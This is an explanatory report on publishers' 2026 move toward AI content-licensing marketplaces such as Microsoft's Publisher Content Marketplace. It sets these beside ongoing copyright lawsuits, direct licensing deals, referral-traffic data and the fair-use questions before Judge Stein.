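# Publishers' 2026 shift from lawsuits and one-off AI deals toward content marketplaces

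## What was reported in February 2026, and what is being sold?

A content marketplace is a platform where many publishers offer articles, archives and other material that many AI companies can license on posted terms. AI companies want this material to build the models behind their chatbots and to answer users' questions. They have simply copied much of it from the open web. Publishers responded mainly by suing for copyright infringement or negotiating contracts with one AI company at a time, while a few start-ups tried to set up marketplaces. In February 2026, Microsoft announced its own marketplace, reporters learned that Amazon was planning another, and the business press began to treat marketplaces as the next stage in publishers' dealings with AI.

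### The reports, in order

Microsoft went first, on 3 February, when Tim Frank, a corporate vice-president, presented its Publisher Content Marketplace in *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026). He named seven US publishers that had helped design it, including the Associated Press, Condé Nast and the magazine group People Inc. Publishers would set their own terms, and Microsoft would report to them on how buyers used their work. The only buyers Frank named were Microsoft itself, for its Copilot assistant, and Yahoo, which was just starting to join.

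On 9 February The Information, a subscription technology-business news site, reported that Amazon had told publishing executives it planned to launch a content marketplace, citing two people who had spoken with Amazon about the project. Juby Babu (2026) relayed the story for Reuters in *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace, The Information reports*, including that Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud-computing arm, had listed the marketplace alongside its core AI tools in slides. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had "nothing specific to share".

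The slides had gone out ahead of an Amazon event for publishers in New York on 10 February. One attendee had expected to hear more about the marketplace, but Amazon announced nothing, according to *Turning scraped content into paid assets*, a weekly briefing from the media and advertising trade publication Digiday. Digiday nonetheless told its readers that a race to build licensing infrastructure was "officially underway". This was a generous reading of one pilot, one plan that Amazon would not confirm, and the purchase of Human Native, a small UK licensing start-up, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The people Digiday spoke to were more careful. Mark Howard, chief operating officer of Time, welcomed Amazon because publishers would have more options. The consultant David Buttle worried that Microsoft might become a gatekeeper. An unnamed publishing executive pointed out that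 AI companies had always been able to get what they wanted by scraping, so they would have to be convinced that paying brought them something better.

The most widely noticed article was Alexandra Bruell's *Marketplaces Are the Next Frontier in Publisher Deals With AI Companies*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 16 February. It described a "new cottage industry" of licensing intermediaries and called it a significant evolution in relations between publishers and companies such as OpenAI, Meta and Perplexity. Bruell cited Frank on the record for Microsoft's plans and unnamed people familiar with the matter for Amazon's. Her third example was Factiva, a service that gathers news for professional customers and now has the right to sell content from more than 8,100 of its news sources for AI use. She disclosed that Factiva belongs to Dow Jones, which also publishes the Journal.

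According to her article, marketplaces attracted interest because large publishers had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars a year, while smaller ones were struggling to get anything comparable. Howard, whose magazine already has a contract with OpenAI, told her that one-off deals "are always going to be desirable, they're just not readily available". On this view, publishers still want contracts and turn to a marketplace when no AI company has offered them one.

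The idea that publishers are shifting away from lawsuits and individual deals comes more from summaries of Bruell's article than from the article itself, in which she did not write that they were abandoning either. One such summary, Business Report's *Inside the AI content marketplace boom*, describes media companies as "increasingly turning to" marketplaces rather than relying solely on deals or litigation. The word "solely" allows for publishers using all three at once.

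Digiday returned to the subject at the end of the month with *The case for and against publisher content marketplaces*. The case in favour rested largely on self-interest. An anonymous publishing executive said that two of the three largest cloud businesses now planned to pay for content, because supplying good information to AI developers would attract those developers to their cloud services. Scott Messer, a publishing consultant, made a comparison with music, where Napster let listeners copy songs for free and Spotify followed once there was a legal way to transact. Marketplaces could give AI companies that legal way. Messer also said that marketplaces "mean nothing until there's real revenue".

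The case against the marketplaces began with the problem the unnamed executive had raised two weeks earlier: as long as scraping stays cheap and carries few consequences, anyone selling licences competes with a free supply. Alan Chapell, a privacy and antitrust lawyer, told Digiday that "right now, the black market is the marketplace." Google was the other difficulty. It sends publishers more readers than any other company, but it maintained that copyright law's fair use doctrine allowed it to use their text without permission, and it had signed few large licences.

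Almost everyone quoted in the Journal and Digiday articles was a publisher, an adviser to publishers or a company hoping to run a marketplace. Microsoft, which would be buying on its own platform, was the only AI developer to speak on the record as a prospective customer. The February coverage is therefore good evidence that publishers wanted to sell through marketplaces, but weak evidence of demand.

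### Training and grounding

AI companies use publishers' text mainly for training and grounding. Training means using text to build a model before users ask it questions. Grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching text when a user asks a question and giving it to the model to answer from. The same article can be used for both.

Suppose a newspaper in Ohio publishes a story on a Tuesday morning: the county hospital will close its maternity ward in March.

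1. **The crawl.** An AI company's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, requests the page. The newspaper's server sends back the text, much as it would to a reader's browser. The newspaper may have posted a file called robots.txt asking AI crawlers to stay away, but the file is only a request, and a crawler's operator can ignore it. The AI company now has a copy.

2. **Training.** The company may add that copy to a collection of billions of other documents. During training, software runs through the collection and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The hospital story shifts those numbers very slightly. The finished model does not keep the story on file, although models can sometimes reproduce passages that occurred often in the collection. All this takes months, so a model already in service on that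 Tuesday knows nothing about the maternity ward.

3. **Retrieval.** On Wednesday a pregnant woman asks a chatbot whether she can still give birth at the county hospital in April. The software around the model turns her question into a search, finds the newspaper's page in an index or fetches it afresh, and picks out the relevant paragraphs.

4. **Grounding.** The software places those paragraphs in front of the model together with the question, and the model composes an answer from them: no, the ward closes in March. There may be a link to the newspaper underneath. If another reader asks the same thing on Thursday, steps 3 and 4 happen again.

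The difference between training and grounding affects pricing. For training, an AI company needs a large body of text once per model. The value of any single article is nearly impossible to isolate, and a publisher's archive may be worth as much as its morning edition. For grounding, the company needs current pages repeatedly, and each use leaves a record that can be counted. A publisher can charge when AI companies crawl its pages, as Newsweek does by billing AI crawlers per thousand pages through the start-up Tollbit, according to Bruell. It can also charge when an AI answer uses its text.

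Marketplaces mostly sell content for grounding. Microsoft offers licences for "specific grounding scenarios", and Factiva's general manager gave Bruell the example of a bank that feeds licensed news into an AI tool to inform its trades as events happen. Direct contracts are moving the same way. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026) explains one reason: developers have already trained on large volumes of publishers' work, so many negotiations concern continuing access instead.

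Some publishers think this lets AI companies off too lightly. The report summarised by Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, opposes treating training and retrieval as separate markets. It argues that journalism adds value in the original training, in fine-tuning (a further round of training on selected material), in grounding, in access to current information and in the credibility of the finished answer. Payment for retrieval alone would leave most of these contributions unpaid. The argument has some merit, since a model can write a competent summary of the hospital story only because it has learned from a great deal of competent prose. But a company that already holds the text has little commercial reason to pay for it, whether or not it has paid before, unless a court or legislature requires it. For that reason, claims about past training have ended up in lawsuits,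 while marketplaces have grown up around retrieval, which AI companies must keep repeating.

### The exchange that paid for the open web

Publishers did not object when search engines crawled their pages for free, because the search engines sent back readers, whom publishers could show advertisements or persuade to subscribe. Microsoft calls this arrangement, which involved no signed agreements, an "implicit value exchange". Readers who arrive through such links are called referral traffic. Chatbots that answer a question in full remove most of the reason to follow a link, as do AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. In a Pew Research Center study of more than 68,000 Google searches by 900 US users, people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in 1% of cases.

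Referral traffic from search is falling fast. The best data series comes from Chartbeat, which measures readership for thousands of news and media sites. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. In the year to July 2026, hundreds of publishers lost 40% of their visits from Google Search, twice the previous year's decline, according to Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026). Search supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views by the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (2026). Individual companies report similar declines. Ziff Davis, a large US digital publisher, said its unpaid Google referrals fell about 37%,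 according to Southern's *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (2026).

Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites Chartbeat data showing that search referrals fell over two years by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for those with more than 100,000. Small publishers generally cannot get a meeting with OpenAI, let alone a contract, which helps explain the appeal of a platform that promises to accept sellers of every size.

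Traffic from chatbots has not made up the difference. ChatGPT referrals more than tripled during 2025, but chatbots together still accounted for less than 1% of page views across Chartbeat's network.

A fall in search referrals is often confused with a fall in readership. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's network fell only about 6% between 2024 and 2025, from 7.64 billion to 7.19 billion, and 2024 had been an unusually busy year for elections. Clicks between pages within a site offset part of the lost search traffic, as did links shared in emails, apps and private messages. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports a steeper drop, using data from the analytics firm Similarweb. US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. But November 2024 included a presidential election, so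 almost any later month would look poor by comparison.

AI's share of the search decline is also less certain than publishers tend to suggest. Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026) reports on a University of Washington paper which estimated that AI Overviews cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. The effect on news could well be larger. For a publisher deciding whether to license its work, though, the cause matters less than the fact that free crawling now brings in far fewer readers than it used to.

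### Lawsuit, direct deal, marketplace

A publisher that wants something in return for its text can sue an AI company for copyright infringement. Such a lawsuit is mostly about copying that has already happened. The publisher asks a judge or jury to find that the company broke the law and to order damages or a change in conduct. In the United States, much depends on whether the copying counts as fair use. A case can take years, and a judgment does not by itself supply anyone with future articles.

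A direct deal is a contract between one publisher and one AI company, with no intermediary. The two sides can set whatever terms they like, and they usually keep them private. If 100 publishers each wanted to license their work to 20 AI companies, they would need 2,000 separate contracts. If all 120 participants joined one marketplace, they would need only 120 agreements, one each. Microsoft is referring to this reduction when it offers an escape from "pairwise agreements". Small publishers benefit most, because their articles may be worth less to any one AI company than the lawyers' time needed to license them.

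The marketplace operator lists the content and the publishers' terms, tracks what buyers use and passes their payments on to publishers. More than a dozen companies now act as intermediaries, up from a handful in 2024, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market*, and they give publishers a clearer view of how AI companies use their work than private contracts do. However, a marketplace listing commits only the publisher and does not oblige AI companies to buy, whereas a court order or a signed contract can require them to pay.

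The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has described publishers' choice as "sign or sue", or occasionally both. News Corp, the owner of Dow Jones, does both. It has a content deal with OpenAI, and two of its subsidiaries have sued Perplexity. It also sells other publishers' work to AI users through Factiva. On 5 February, two days after Microsoft's announcement, News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, told investors that the company was building a moat around its journalism and filling it with crocodiles, sharks and lawyers, the most dangerous of the three.

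## Have publishers turned away from lawsuits and one-off deals?

Publishers have kept suing AI companies since February 2026, in one case on behalf of nearly 400 newspapers, and the largest have kept signing contracts with one AI company at a time. Several of the publishers behind Microsoft's marketplace have also signed direct deals, and at least one of them has sued as well.

### Before and after February 2026

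The dates of individual suits and deals are a better guide than differences between trackers' totals, because each tracker covers different things. In February 2025, Brown's *Platforms and Publishers* listed 100 deals between technology companies and publishers, including revenue-sharing schemes. Rob Kelly's spreadsheet, which had 99 entries in September 2026, includes companies outside the news business, such as Yelp. The trade publication Press Gazette concentrates on news publishers, and its tracker, Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), listed about 41 deals and 23 lawsuits by early June. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) listed more than 40 deals in late November.

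Lawsuits were already multiplying before February. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which has kept a running list since 2024, counted 65 copyright suits against AI companies by 5 December 2025, up from 51 in mid-September. The list covers plaintiffs of every kind, and news publishers filed several of the latest suits. In late November, nine regional publishers that MediaNews Group owns or manages sued OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $10 billion, according to *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). U.S. News & World Report sued at the same time. Within days, The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune each sued Perplexity, an AI search company.

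Publishers kept suing after February, and some of the suits grew much larger. CNN sued Perplexity in the spring. In June, local and regional publishers of nearly 400 newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft, calling the copying a "death knell" for local journalism, according to the Irish Sun's *Newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for mass copyright infringement*. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued the same two companies on 4 September. Abu-Fadel's *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) also lists Wikihow and the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil among the plaintiffs, and reports more than a dozen publisher cases against OpenAI. USA Today Co., one of the largest US newspaper owners, brought its own case in October.

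The Times and a group of regional papers have also accused Brave, a software company, of acting as a "dealer" that scrapes news and sells it to AI developers for training, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. If this is true, Brave has been running a content marketplace without the publishers, and licensed marketplaces will struggle to match its prices.

Deadlines may explain part of the rush to sue. US copyright law generally gives an owner three years to sue, so a publisher that learned in 2023 that ChatGPT had trained on its articles was running out of time in 2026. But publishers that had lost interest in litigation could have let the deadline pass.

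Direct deals did not stop in February either. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all signed publishers in the second half of 2025, according to Digiday's review of that year. Meta's only known licence was with the news agency Reuters until December 2025, when it signed seven publishers, including CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and USA Today. It added News Corp in March 2026. The British newspaper group Reach licensed its work to Amazon, and the Brazilian newspaper Folha signed with both Google and OpenAI.

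The latest of these contracts is Condé Nast's multi-year agreement with Meta, which Davies (2026) reported on 30 November in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Condé Nast publishes Vogue and The New Yorker and is one of the seven companies that helped Microsoft design its marketplace. According to Davies's sources, its departing chief executive, Roger Lynch, disclosed the deal at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people. Neither company had announced it when the article appeared. Companies can keep contracts secret, unlike lawsuits, so every tracker probably counts too few deals.

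### What direct deals pay, and to whom

Only a few deal amounts have become public, and most of those come from unnamed sources. Everything-PR warns that for most deals on its list, at least one party has not confirmed the terms.

| Publisher | AI company | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, from May 2024 |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years, from March 2026 |
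| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| People Inc. | Meta | Flat fee for unlimited access over several years; sum undisclosed |
| Reach | Amazon | Payment according to use; sum undisclosed |

News Corp's two contracts could together bring in about $100 million a year. Kelly, who used to run a licensing business at the magazine publisher CMP Media, told The Media Copilot that such sums look small next to a media company's revenue but large next to its profit, because the publisher has already paid for the journalism. He calls the income "gravy". People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026. It named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, so the total gives little indication of what Meta alone pays.

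Below this top tier, the sums are much smaller. OpenAI offered some publishers only $1 million to $5 million a year, according to Tobitt. Kelly describes mid-sized publishers as squeezed because they lack the lawyers that big publishers have and gain little from the exposure that small publishers mostly want. CJR judged in December 2025 that the vast majority of news publishers lacked the means for either a formal deal or a lawsuit.

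Small publishers are also at a disadvantage because of what AI companies want to buy. Meta is expanding Muse, its personal assistant, into new countries, where users will ask about local news, sport and politics, and about what to buy. David Buttle told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. AI companies have reason to negotiate with a publisher whose work helps answer thousands of common questions. The Ohio newspaper may have the only account of the maternity ward's closure, but very few of a chatbot's users will ever ask about it.

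Pooling helps small newspapers in court as well as in the market. By suing OpenAI together in June, the owners of nearly 400 newspapers could share the cost of one lawsuit. Litigation is expensive, slow and uncertain, but the suit makes it harder to argue that small publishers are drawn to marketplaces because they cannot sue.

### The case that most publishers are waiting for

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 the federal courts combined its case with about a dozen similar ones from authors and publishers, and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision on the main questions without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders with views on the outcome. Hendrix expected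 him to take up fair use soon, but Stein had not ruled by mid-November.

A lot of money depends on his decision. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the news publishers accuse the companies of infringing their rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. At the usual statutory minimum of $750 a work, damages would be about $8.1 billion. The actual sum could be far smaller if a court treated a whole newspaper issue as one work, or far larger if it found the infringement deliberate.

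OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from articles and do not reproduce them. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 outputs that copied the publishers' text word for word, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This is good evidence that ChatGPT rarely recites articles, although OpenAI hired the expert. But a count of verbatim copies leaves out paraphrases, which can also spare users a visit to the newspaper's site. The publishers contest retrieval as well as training. They also deny giving the companies an implied licence, which is permission that a court infers from an owner's conduct, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

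### The unsealed documents

On 17 September the court unsealed a memorandum in which the publishers quote their opponents' internal messages and testimony. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products, which he called "largely substitutive" and likely to become more so. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called its models "excellent at news". A Microsoft executive warned of a "doom loop" that would damage both the company's models and the web. Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, described the copying as perhaps the "largest theft of labor in human history", according to Katz (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'*.

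The publishers' lawyers chose these quotations from a very large set of documents, and employees' opinions about theft do not settle a legal question. Turley's remark matters more than Hecht's because it bears on whether ChatGPT replaces the publishers' own products. Alan Chapell thought it "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Another lawyer, whom Digiday did not name, considered the documents damaging but not decisive, since judges have found some AI training transformative. Abu-Fadel's *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (2026) reports both views and concludes that any gain in publishers' bargaining power depends on the court.

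The memorandum cites a comparison from Microsoft's own records of how often users clicked through to the Times and the Daily News. The click-through rate was 83% to 93% lower from Copilot, the company's chatbot, than from Bing, its conventional search engine, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that chatbots give people information they would otherwise have visited the source to get.

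The comparison also matters to publishers considering a contract. Digiday found that direct deals typically include attribution in AI products, and attribution is worth more if readers click on it. Both newspapers are suing Microsoft, so the comparison cannot show whether a licensed publisher would have done better. But a drop this large suggests that publishers should value a deal for its fee more than for any readers it brings.

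### The Justice Department's argument

On 1 September, the Trump administration's Justice Department sided with OpenAI in a statement of interest, a filing that lets the government give its opinion in a lawsuit between other parties. Stein is free to ignore it. The filing surprised key government agencies, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*.

The department's main legal argument was that Stein should treat training and outputs as separate uses. It said that copying an article to train a model is highly transformative because the developer wants the statistical patterns in the language and the public never sees the copy. If a model later reproduces protected text, a court can deal with that output separately. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that this would narrow the claims considerably, because plaintiffs often use infringing outputs to attack the training.

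The department also rejected the theory of market dilution, which some judges and officials have suggested. Under this theory, AI could harm authors by flooding the market with competing work, even if none of it copies anyone in particular. The department said that only outputs that substitute for protected expression cause the kind of harm copyright law recognises. The law professor Matthew Sag agrees about dilution but thinks the department separates training from outputs too strictly. He argues that if a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels reliably produced close imitations of them, a court could learn something about the purpose of the training from those outputs.

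The rest of the filing concerned economic policy. The department argued that only the largest technology companies could afford to license everything they train on, so a licensing requirement would entrench them and "function primarily as large subsidies for old mainstream media". It said the requirement would also put US companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors that ignore US copyright. In a footnote, the department took no position on whether a licensing system would be workable (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). A Times spokesman told the Associated Press that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work those companies had stolen (Newsday, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). Two days later, Newsday sued OpenAI.

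The argument about small developers is somewhat persuasive when access requires a $50 million annual contract. It is weaker when a marketplace charges for each use, since a start-up with few users would pay very little. But the department was writing about training, for which a developer needs an enormous amount of text before it has any customers.

The distinction between training and outputs may matter more to the marketplaces than the department's view of either, because they sell content mostly for grounding, which leads directly to an output. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked the court on 29 October for permission to file a brief supporting neither side. According to Rijo, it thinks training the models behind ChatGPT is likely fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. If Stein agreed, OpenAI would owe publishers nothing for having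 trained on their archives but would still need permission to reproduce their new articles in answers.

### Do unpaid licence fees count as harm?

Selling content can help a publisher in court because of how US judges assess fair use. They weigh four factors. The first is the purpose of the copying, and it favours a defendant whose use is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose. The fourth is the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. Publishers argue that this market includes licences for AI, and that every AI company that copies without paying harms it.

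But if an unpaid fee alone counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner, because every defendant in a copyright case has failed to pay one. The Second Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Stein, addressed this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* in 1994. A scientist at the oil company had photocopied journal articles for his files. The court counted lost fees, but only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying licences met the test, partly because publishers had set up a clearinghouse to sell them.

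A content marketplace looks a lot like that clearinghouse. A publisher can point to posted terms, a working payment system and at least a few paying customers, which is better evidence than a claim that somebody might have bought a licence. However, the Second Circuit later limited the rule. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a book about the Grateful Dead had reproduced small copies of old concert posters without permission. The court found the use transformative and refused to count the unpaid fees, even though the book's publisher had paid other owners for pictures. A market therefore helps a publisher much less if a judge has already found the use transformative.

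Rulings on AI since 2025 have followed the same pattern:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 against a start-up that had copied summaries of court cases to train a rival legal search tool. He did not consider the use transformative, and he counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Ross's appeal was still before the Third Circuit in September 2026.
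- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that training on books was highly transformative. He accepted that a market for training licences could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle authors to it. His ruling did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.
- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative and rejected the claim for lost licence fees as circular. It was Chhabria who then raised market dilution as a better argument, though he ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of it.

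None of these decisions binds Stein. *Thomson Reuters* is the least similar to his case because Ross's search tool did not generate text. The two chatbot decisions favour OpenAI on training. The US Copyright Office offers publishers more support. In its May 2025 report, the Office treated developing licensing markets as relevant to fair use, and said that copying expressive works from pirate sites to make competing content was unlikely to be fair use, especially where licences were reasonably available. It also recommended letting those markets develop without government intervention for now, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*. The Justice Department told Stein that he did not have to defer to the Office's view.

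Sag's practical objection to the publishers' argument is that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but will never extend to the trillions of words a leading model needs. He expects a market to form only for concentrated, valuable collections such as Reddit's. If he is right, News Corp's ability to sell its articles is little evidence of a market for everything else on the web. The objection is weaker for grounding, where an AI company can fetch a few pages from a limited number of publishers and pay only for those.

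### Why publishers sue and sell at once

Buttle, who founded Spur, a coalition that hopes to license publishers' work, told Digiday in September, "The defendants' own conduct establishes that the content has a market price". He was referring partly to evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI had priced and exchanged content between themselves. AI companies have also signed many contracts with publishers. Buttle has an interest in the conclusion, and *Bartz* and *Kadrey* show that a market price does not guarantee a right to be paid. But a finding that training is transformative cannot settle disputes over grounding, and in those disputes each new licence gives publishers more evidence that a market exists.

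Lawsuits in turn give AI companies a reason to buy licences, and a suit can be a stage in negotiating one. Folha's suit against OpenAI ended with a commercial agreement that the two companies signed in 2026. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the Times too, before it sells shares to the public, and thinks the terms might let the Times sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers. This is one observer's forecast, and at the end of October OpenAI was still accusing the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday".

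Selling can also hurt a publisher's lawsuit somewhat. If the publisher has accepted a low price, the defendant can cite it when arguing about damages. A marketplace without buyers would be worse, because OpenAI could cite it as proof that no market was likely to develop.

The decision could change which route publishers choose. Lawyers and licensing specialists told Davies and Guaglione that a clear win for the Times would probably encourage more lawsuits and raise the price of a licence. A win for OpenAI on training alone would leave publishers with little to claim for past copying and push them further towards selling current articles through marketplaces. If Stein also ruled that retrieval was fair use, publishers would have to rely on paywalls and technical barriers to give AI companies a reason to pay.

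Publishers that can afford to are combining lawsuits with licensing deals. The Times sells its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. CNN licenses its work to Meta and is suing Perplexity. USA Today Co. has gone furthest, signing contracts with Perplexity and Meta, joining Microsoft's marketplace as a launch partner, and adding its name to Really Simple Licensing, a scheme that lets publishers set terms collectively. Then, in October 2026, it sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on its newspapers without paying, according to Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*.

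Marketplaces have thus added a third route without replacing lawsuits or one-off deals. The marketplace gives USA Today Co. a way to reach buyers with which it has no contract or dispute. It matters more to a small newspaper without contracts or lawyers, because it may be the paper's only way to get paid by AI companies.

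## How do Microsoft's and Amazon's marketplaces work?

Microsoft's marketplace is still a pilot, with about eight publishers and two known buyers, one of which is Microsoft itself. Amazon does not appear to have launched its marketplace. A small newspaper therefore cannot count on income from either company yet. Microsoft has described its system in enough detail to trace how an article gets from publisher to buyer, but it has disclosed very few figures.

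### How a publisher joins

Microsoft started the pilot around August 2025, six months before it announced the marketplace, according to Digiday. Nikhil Kolar, who runs publisher products at Microsoft AI, said in Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace* that Microsoft did so because AI companies were negotiating with publishers one at a time, sometimes for months, with little trust between them. Microsoft's product team held about 430 meetings with publishers in 2025, according to AdExchanger's *Microsoft To Publishers* (2026). Publishers most often told Kolar that they felt powerless ("Social happened to us, mobile happened to us, search happened to us"), and they did not want the same to happen with AI.

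People Inc. was the first publisher to join Microsoft's marketplace. In November 2025 its chief executive, Neil Vogel, told shareholders that Microsoft would pay "a la carte", for each use, whereas OpenAI pays a lump sum for "all you can eat", according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025). He said he was happy with either. USA Today Co., then called Gannett, disclosed that it had joined at about the same time, and the Associated Press and Business Insider soon followed. Kristin Heitmann, AP's chief revenue officer, called the marketplace "very early days and experimental" in Digiday's *Associated Press deal cements Microsoft’s quiet rise in AI licensing*. She wanted AP to be able to object to decisions it disliked, for itself and for the news organisations that buy its reports.

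Microsoft negotiated these first contracts individually, so the pilot's members still had to go through the negotiations that a marketplace should make unnecessary. Kolar wants to replace them with a standard contract that a publisher can accept with a click. Microsoft made the same change at MSN, its news portal, which now carries 18,000 brands. Kolar used the pilot to find out which uses publishers would allow, what they wanted to control and what restrictions their content already carried. The standard contract was unfinished in February, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced since then that it is ready.

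Publishers outside the pilot can fill in an interest form, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace* (2026). Microsoft promises to support publishers of all sizes, including specialised and independent ones, and says that those who join will keep ownership of their work. Its announcement gives no admission criteria beyond a wish for "values-aligned partners".

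After joining, a publisher has to work out which parts of its articles it can sell. The Ohio newspaper's own reporter may have written the maternity ward story, but the photograph above it might belong to an agency that licensed it only for the paper's website. Kolar said that one of Microsoft's first tasks was to let publishers clean up such material before offering the rest. Similarly, if the paper had run an AP wire report about the closure, AP would own the text, and the same words would appear on many other newspapers' sites. Microsoft has not explained publicly how it decides whom to pay in such cases.

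Publishers then set their terms. Tim Frank, the Microsoft vice-president who announced the marketplace, told Bruell that the goal was for publishers to choose their own prices, which could depend on an article's age or the type of content. A publisher that already has a contract with an AI company will also be able to use the marketplace only to deliver content under that contract, at the price the two have agreed. People Inc., which has a contract with Meta, could in principle supply Meta this way, though neither Microsoft nor any publisher has publicly named a contract that works like this.

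Microsoft hopes to list maps, product catalogues and health information as well as news, according to Axios' April 2026 article *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet*. Books were missing at the start, and Publishers Weekly pointed out that Microsoft had designed the marketplace without any book publishers.

According to Axios, Microsoft is also working on standards for the information that AI platforms can use freely, such as the time of sunset. That is an easy case, because copyright does not protect facts and anyone can look up the time. But the closure of the maternity ward is also a fact, even if a reporter spent a week establishing it. The newspaper owns its account of the closure and can put it behind a paywall, but once the news is out, an AI company may find the same fact on a local radio station's site. How Microsoft's standards treat such facts matters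 a lot to news publishers, but Axios gives no harder example than the sunset.

### How a buyer uses and pays for an article

Buyers license content for grounding, which Kolar described to AdExchanger as drawing on current, trusted sources through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside data. He said Microsoft was concentrating on grounding rather than training.

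Suppose a start-up runs an AI assistant for expectant parents and wants reliable local health news. It would find the Ohio newspaper in the marketplace and accept its terms. When a user in the county asked where she could give birth in April, the assistant would answer from the newspaper's story. Microsoft's system would record the use, and the newspaper would later receive a usage report and a payment. Microsoft has described these stages only in outline and has not said publicly how a buyer searches the listings, or whether a licence covers single articles, a subject or a whole archive.

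The reports should tell publishers how often buyers use their content, how it shapes the answers and where demand is highest, according to Chambers (2026) in *New Microsoft platform lets publishers set terms for AI content use*, an article in a magazine produced with Microsoft's support. The Ohio newspaper, for example, might learn that people ask chatbots about the hospital far more often than about the school board. It could then assign its reporters accordingly and raise its price for health coverage.

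However, publishers have to trust Microsoft's usage figures. A newspaper can see in its own server logs when a crawler fetches a page, but it can't independently check how often a model uses its marketplace articles to answer questions. Microsoft itself counts the Copilot uses it has to pay for. It may well count them honestly, but it has not said whether publishers can have the count audited.

It is also unclear what counts as a use. Barbara Peng, Business Insider's chief executive, told her staff that Microsoft would pay when their journalism "is used in its AI-generated results" (Roush, 2025, *Business Insider joining Microsoft content marketplace*). Axios describes payment for citations. Jonathan Roberts, People Inc.'s chief innovation officer, said at AdExchanger's conference that a publisher gets paid any time its data informs an AI tool's reasoning. Payments could differ considerably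 under these descriptions. If the assistant retrieves articles about the hospital from five publishers, relies on three and cites two, then two publishers would be paid for citations, but at least three would be paid for informing its reasoning. The contracts presumably define use, but none is public.

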